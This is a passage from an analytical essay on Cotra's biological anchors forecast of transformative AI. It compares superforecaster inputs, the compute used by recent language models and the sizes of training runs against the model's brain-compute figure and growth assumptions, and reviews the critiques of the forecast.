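Other forecasters expected much slower growth. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Some questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model, and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into it in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

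| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (as revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

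(Hadshar gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years, whereas Epoch AI gives two. With the longer time, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves a neural network anchor by about five years instead of four and a half.)

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the median moves from 2050 to about 2090. When Hadshar used the most aggressive inputs in the superforecasters' ranges, the median was about 2065, and with the most conservative it was later than 2100. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference from Cotra's forecast than any other input.

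The superforecasters' answers don't perfectly match the inputs the model needs. They predicted the retail price of a chip, but large companies pay a third to a half of that. Their estimate of algorithmic progress came from a question about classifying images, and Cotra expected slower progress on anything as general as transformative AI. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. They probably wouldn't have accepted the model, since their direct estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave 35% with their inputs.

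Some of their forecasts also failed quickly. Hadshar reported in 2023 that the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the best chips gain 0.1 orders of magnitude in price-performance per year, which means prices halve every three years. That is closer to Cotra's estimate of 2.5 years than to the superforecasters' 4.1.

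Hadshar left Cotra's distribution of training compute unchanged, and therefore the brain figure too. Changing the growth inputs lowered the chance for 2050 by 26 percentage points, more than the 20 points that a brain figure of 10^17 would remove. Reasonable disagreement about spending and prices therefore changed the forecast more than a hundredfold error in the brain figure would.

An error in the brain figure also matters more when affordable compute grows slowly. In the superforecasters' estimates, falling prices and rising budgets add only about 0.11 orders of magnitude per year. Algorithms improve quickly at first, but if Cotra's limits still apply, algorithmic improvements for the medium-horizon anchor end after 16 years. From then on, a tenfold error in the brain figure takes more than 16 years to make up. The same error could therefore shift the forecast date by less than two years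 or more than sixteen, depending on how fast affordable compute is growing at the time.

A low enough brain figure can also make slow budget growth irrelevant, because someone can already afford the training run. Hadshar calls the model "very sensitive" to the distribution of training compute and points out that even the superforecasters' inputs allow very early dates if the compute requirement is low enough.

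### Growth as a single number

Cotra gave training compute a broad probability distribution but used a single value for each growth rate, and critics objected to this. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* changes her growth assumptions and arrives at a later and more uncertain date. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also thought the model was overconfident because it treats price trends and algorithmic progress as fixed, but he expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did.

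Their objection affects the brain figure too. An error of one order of magnitude seems to shift the forecast by a definite number of years if growth rates are fixed, but the shift becomes a range if they are uncertain. A high brain figure combined with slow growth delays the forecast by much more than either would alone.

A forecast date is hard to trace back to one input, as one comparison shows. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* centred the training compute for transformative AI on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude, and gave a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. A commenter compared this with a model of AI takeoff that used 10^31 FLOP, had a median date of 2033 for full automation, and gave a 28% chance for 2030. The commenter thought that one order of magnitude of training compute couldn't explain much of the gap.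 The growth rates support this, since compute grows by that much in about a year at the recent pace and in two and a half years at Cotra's. A change of less than a factor of four in the brain figure would be enough to shift training compute by one order of magnitude.

### Compared with the horizon and the other anchors

The effective horizon length, Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, ranges over nine orders of magnitude. Counting spikes leaves a range of only four for brain compute, but with an elasticity of 1.8, that becomes about seven orders of magnitude in training compute.

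A fairer comparison uses ranges equally likely to contain the truth. Cotra's weights for the neural network anchors imply that the middle 60% for the horizon runs from about a minute and a half to a month, or 4.4 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's probabilities for a model that copies the brain neuron by neuron put the middle 60% for brain compute between roughly 2 × 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP/s, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. That range produces a spread of more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute, nearly twice what the horizon contributes.

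Those probabilities probably exaggerate the uncertainty in Cotra's figure, because her model doesn't have to copy the brain's structure. The horizon would matter more than the brain figure if the middle 60% of the brain figure's distribution covered less than about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra may have had a range that narrow in mind, but her distributions suggest the brain figure adds a lot of uncertainty. She explains in Part 3 that the genome anchor has a narrower distribution than the neural network anchors mainly because its parameter count comes from the genome instead of the brain figure.

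*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the differences between the horizon anchors matter little when AI has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude. This argument is more convincing at recent growth rates than at Cotra's. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. At the recent pace, that gap takes about seven years to cross, but under Cotra's trends and limits it moves the forecast from 2035 to 2062.

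The proposals that Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed make the evolution anchor uncertain by even more orders of magnitude, but this affects the forecast dates much less. In the imitation of Cotra's model above, the evolution anchor contributes only about two percentage points to the chance for 2050. Putting it out of reach would delay the median by about two years, less than a tenfold error in the brain figure would.

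Cotra told Filan in an interview that her whole distribution of training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in the brain figure accounts for only 1.8 of them, but differences within much of that span don't affect the date. Any requirement below 4 × 10^26 FLOP is affordable at the start of her projection. At the other end, her limits allow a project to buy about 2 × 10^36 FLOP in 2100, which better algorithms could stretch to the equivalent of about 2 × 10^39 for the medium horizon. Any requirement above that, however far above, means no transformative AI this century. The date varies only across the 13 or so orders in between, and a tenfold error in the brain figure covers about a seventh of them.

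## What AI systems built since 2020 show about the figure

When Cotra chose 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, GPT-3 was new and no AI system could do a day's work in an office. In the six years since, companies have released larger and better-trained models. Those whose sizes are public use 1,000 to 30,000 times less computation than Cotra's figure.

### What it takes to run a current model

A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Many recent models contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of these groups for each token. The parameters used for a token are called active, and only these add to the computation needed to process it.

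Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released in October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, so it uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. People read about four words, or roughly five tokens, per second. Mistral Large 4 therefore uses about 5 × 10^11 FLOP to process the text a person reads in one second, which is 20,000 times less than the model figure and 2,000 times less than the brain figure.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | FLOP per subjective second | Model figure divided by this |
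|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 2 × 10^12 | 6,000 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 7 × 10^11 | 14,000 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 5 × 10^12 | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | 4 × 10^12 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 4 × 10^11 | 27,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 3 × 10^11 | 31,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 49 billion | 5 × 10^11 | 20,000 |

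These estimates leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. On the other hand, Cotra's conversion for GPT-3 implies three tokens per second rather than five. Neither correction is nearly large enough to close the gap.

Companies don't publish the sizes of their most capable models. But even a model with a hundred times as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4 would use 5 × 10^13 FLOP per subjective second, 200 times less than the assumed 10^16.

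Mistral Large 4 falls within the range of 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, which Cotra thought was "quite unlikely" to be enough for a transformative model. She reasoned that human designs would have to be much more efficient than the brains natural selection had found, and she didn't think the evidence from other technologies supported that.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast considerably earlier. A reader commenting on the post suggested one reason small models do so well. An animal can't easily get more training data, because it would have to live longer or have faster neurons. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. A company, however, can train a smaller model on far more data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 100,000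 years to read.

Another reader objected that a larger model learns faster from the same new data, and that this speed matters more for general intelligence than what a model already knows. If so, a small model could know as much as a person but be worse at learning a new job.

### Bees, mice and programmers

Cotra noted in 2020 that her framework ranked the AI models of the time only somewhat above bees and well below mice in capability. She didn't find this "obviously inconsistent" with what those models could do.

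The framework gives a similar ranking for Mistral Large 4. Cotra allows one FLOP per synapse per second, which puts a mouse's brain at 10^12 FLOP/s, and the tenfold adjustment raises the requirement for a mouse-like model to 10^13 FLOP/s. Mistral Large 4 uses a twentieth of that.

*GPT-175bee* compares parameters with synapses instead. It takes about 140,000 neurons from a part of the honeybee's brain and allows 7,000 synapses for each, or roughly a billion in total. GPT-3 is therefore a 175-bee model, about the size of a hedgehog, while PaLM's 540 billion parameters roughly match the synapses of a chinchilla. (Cotra's count of 10^12 synapses would make a mouse larger than either, so these comparisons are very rough.)

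Modern language models seem far more impressive than a mouse. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

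But mice can do things that language models can't, such as controlling a body, and evolution never selected them for writing software. Cotra raised this problem in 2022, explaining that she had been unsure what her framework implied about near-term progress because nobody knows how well mice would code if people had bred them for it over thousands of years. Ranking an animal against a machine is therefore a poor test of the figure unless both do the same task.

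*How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compares bees with machine learning models on few-shot image classification, which means learning to tell new kinds of image apart from only a few examples. The models performed as well as bees with about 1,000 times less compute. Putting this ratio into Cotra's model, with everything else unchanged, moves the median forecast from 2050 to 2035. The author recommended moving it only to about 2045, because the result depended on many approximations and judgement calls.

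This contradicts the direction of Cotra's adjustment, which assumes human designs are less efficient than natural ones. It also differs from her comparison of a bee with a StarCraft program, where the two seemed about equally impressive for their computing power. But a bee uses its brain for much more than classifying images, so the ratio may mostly reflect how much of the bee's brain the comparison counts.

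### Hidden reasoning and parallel attempts

Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They can also attempt a problem many times in parallel and choose the best answer. Both methods increase the compute used per decision without changing the compute per token, which makes it unclear what should count as a subjective second.

For example, suppose a problem takes an engineer ten minutes, and a model the size of Mistral Large 4 solves it after writing 20,000 hidden tokens, which uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If every token counts as experience, the model has worked for 4,000 subjective seconds at the usual 5 × 10^11 FLOP each. Dividing the same total by the engineer's 600 seconds instead gives about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second of human work. A hundred attempts in parallel would raise this to 3 × 10^14. Reaching 10^16 FLOP per second of human work would take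 about 60 million tokens.

People already disagreed about whether to count compute per token or per context when they discussed GPT-3. In *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same*, a commenter estimated that GPT-3 uses about 10^12 FLOP per token and suspected that someone who found it comparable to a brain had counted a context of about 1,000 tokens. The commenter argued that if a person writes one token per second, GPT-3's 10^12 FLOP should be compared with perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 for the brain. That seems right for a model that writes its answer directly, but the total for 1,000 tokens would be a better measure for a model that writes a thousand hidden tokens for each visible one.

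Hidden reasoning also raises training compute less than a larger model would, because it adds no parameters and so needs no extra data. If it raised compute per subjective second a thousandfold, training compute would rise by the same factor, whereas Cotra's formula would predict a rise of about 250,000-fold.

### Training runs compared with the anchors

The compute used to train these systems is closer to Cotra's anchors than the compute used to run them is to her model figure. The table uses Meta's reported total for Llama 3.1 and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Her anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so the last column adjusts for later improvements at the rate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which is threefold per year.

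| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^27 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^28 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | more than 10^26 | more than 2 × 10^28 |

After this adjustment, GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 have reached the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP. GPT-4.5 would still need up to 500 times more compute to reach the short-horizon median and about a million times more to reach the medium-horizon median. Without the adjustment, GPT-4.5 would need roughly a hundred times more compute to reach the lifetime median.

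The adjustment already conflicts with Cotra's hundredfold limit on algorithmic improvement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, because a threefold yearly improvement exceeds that limit in a little over four years. But the improvement measured in today's models may not fully apply to a transformative one.

If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold per year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the brain figure were 10^13 or 10^14 instead of 10^15, the short-horizon median would be 3 × 10^27 or 2 × 10^29 FLOP, respectively, and training runs would already have passed both. The absence of a transformative model is therefore some evidence against combining a low brain figure with a short horizon, but little evidence against combining it with a medium or long horizon.

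### Too high, or not yet tested?

On one reading of this evidence, a transformative model needs much less than 10^16 FLOP/s. Models that use about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second already do a wide range of intellectual work, and better training keeps making models of a given size more useful. It would be surprising if the remaining abilities needed ten thousand times as much computation. After Google released PaLM, one participant in the online discussions became much less convinced that transformative AI would need 10^16 FLOP/s. Another thought Cotra had set some inputs too conservatively, including the transformative model's FLOP/s, and expected transformative AI in the 2020s after changing them.

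The other reading is that today's systems can't show how much compute a transformative model needs, because they haven't transformed the world. Cotra's definition requires the economy to grow ten times faster, which hasn't happened. She also expected smaller models trained on short tasks to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service, routine coding and research assistance, so success in those areas doesn't contradict her figure.

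Some people have concluded that the figure is too low. One commenter pointed out that computers as powerful as the brain are now common, and that AlphaStar's training used as much computation as a human brain does in several years. Since neither had led to transformative AI, the commenter expected transformative AI to take much more compute than a brain uses and gave more weight to the evolution anchor. But a long training horizon would also explain the delay, without requiring a larger model.

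The case that the figure is too high seems stronger than it was in 2020, because small models can do a growing range of tasks. If these models mostly need better training to gain the abilities they still lack, the figure is probably too high by several orders of magnitude. If those abilities depend on learning new skills as efficiently as people do, a much larger model might still be necessary. Long reasoning makes this evidence harder to interpret, since a small model that reasons for a long time could use nearly as much computation per decision as a large model that answers at once.

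A transformative model that used 10^12 FLOP per subjective second would show that the brain was a poor guide to how large the model had to be. It wouldn't refute the 10^16 FLOP/s figure, which is only an estimate of how much compute is sufficient.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

Two years after her report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given about 15% by 2036.

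The most important change was in what she thought a model would have to do. She had imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning research might be enough, because AI systems could then quickly develop better ones that automate the rest of science. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating them all, so she lowered her estimate of the model size needed.

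It also led her to lower her estimate of the horizon length. She had expected a transformative model to need long training tasks to learn new skills efficiently, and she still hadn't seen much evidence of a way to teach this with less compute. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need that ability. There is plenty of code to train on, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thought and experiment that went into it.

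She therefore gave substantial weight to a new possibility, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon would be about one second, compared with a midpoint of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the shorter horizon reduces the requirement about thirtyfold for a model of the same size, though that size is still based on the brain.

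Cotra also revised her 2020 assumption that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, which she now considered nearly ten times too low. She expected profitable AI products to attract more research spending and AI systems to speed up research, and her fixed growth trends had included neither effect. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, and performance on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.

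None of these changes revised the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The model figure fell only because the model had less to do, and Cotra didn't say how much the figure fell. Alexander guesses that her forecast has probably moved even earlier since then.

### The error in the growth rates

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error in Bio Anchors mainly to its forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient per year, but the actual rate was about 200%. They forecast spending and hardware prices fairly accurately but left out the growing length of training runs, which lets a company get more computation from the same chips.

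Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The most efficient classifier of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

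She then assumed slower progress, with a halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Her adjustment made the error worse but didn't cause most of it. A halving time of 16 months means a 1.7-fold improvement per year, still far below threefold. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. According to later research, measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task's difficulty. AlexNet's performance was an easy target that left little room for improvement, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

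Over six years, the difference between 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute compounds to a factor of about 700. For a neural network anchor, this brings the date forward as much as lowering the brain figure about 40-fold. If transformative AI arrives early, the date alone won't show which input was wrong. The compute needed to run a system is a better test of the figure, because it doesn't depend on how fast budgets have grown or algorithms have improved.

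Correcting the growth rates can also change a forecast even if the brain figure stays the same. Starting from the equivalent of 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026 and growing 10.7-fold per year, compute would reach the medium-horizon median in about 2031. At the measured rate, algorithmic progress has nearly reached Cotra's thousandfold limit for that anchor. If it stopped at that limit, the date would be about 2035. Both dates assume that spending can keep growing fast enough.

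Alexander criticises the anchors for their horizons rather than for the brain figure. He argues that AI systems have moved past tasks that take seconds, and that this rules out the short-horizon anchor. This argument confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change to the model during training. If a model trained mostly to predict the next token can complete tasks that take hours, this suggests that short-horizon training works for longer tasks than expected.

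*Open Thread 422* reports that a reader, Schneider-Joseph, criticized the model figure on the grounds that most comparisons behind the tenfold adjustment had little to do with machine learning.

### A reply to the review

In a reply to Alexander, a user of the forum LessWrong argued that he hadn't criticized the method enough. The user considers the compute required for AGI the hard part of the forecast and thinks Cotra got it seriously wrong. This criticism applies to all the anchors, including those based on the brain, but the user doesn't propose a different brain figure.

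Its main argument concerns rough estimates that multiply several guesses together. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five, which is often good enough. But the method fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer, and the author thinks the evolution anchor, which relies on nematodes, shows that Cotra's process could produce such guesses. Averaging the anchors then makes a bad guess harder to notice without correcting it.

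The reply also disputes Alexander's view that no major change of method has occurred. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The author attributes much of the recent progress to reasoning that models do when they are used, and considers this the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted would upset a forecast based on training compute.

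A commenter defended Cotra on this point, arguing that longer reasoning gave a large one-time gain, but that its cost rises with every task and can soon exceed the cost of hiring a person. On this view, longer reasoning can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute, except in narrow fields. If the commenter is right, very long reasoning can only partly replace a larger model, and how large that model must be is still unknown.
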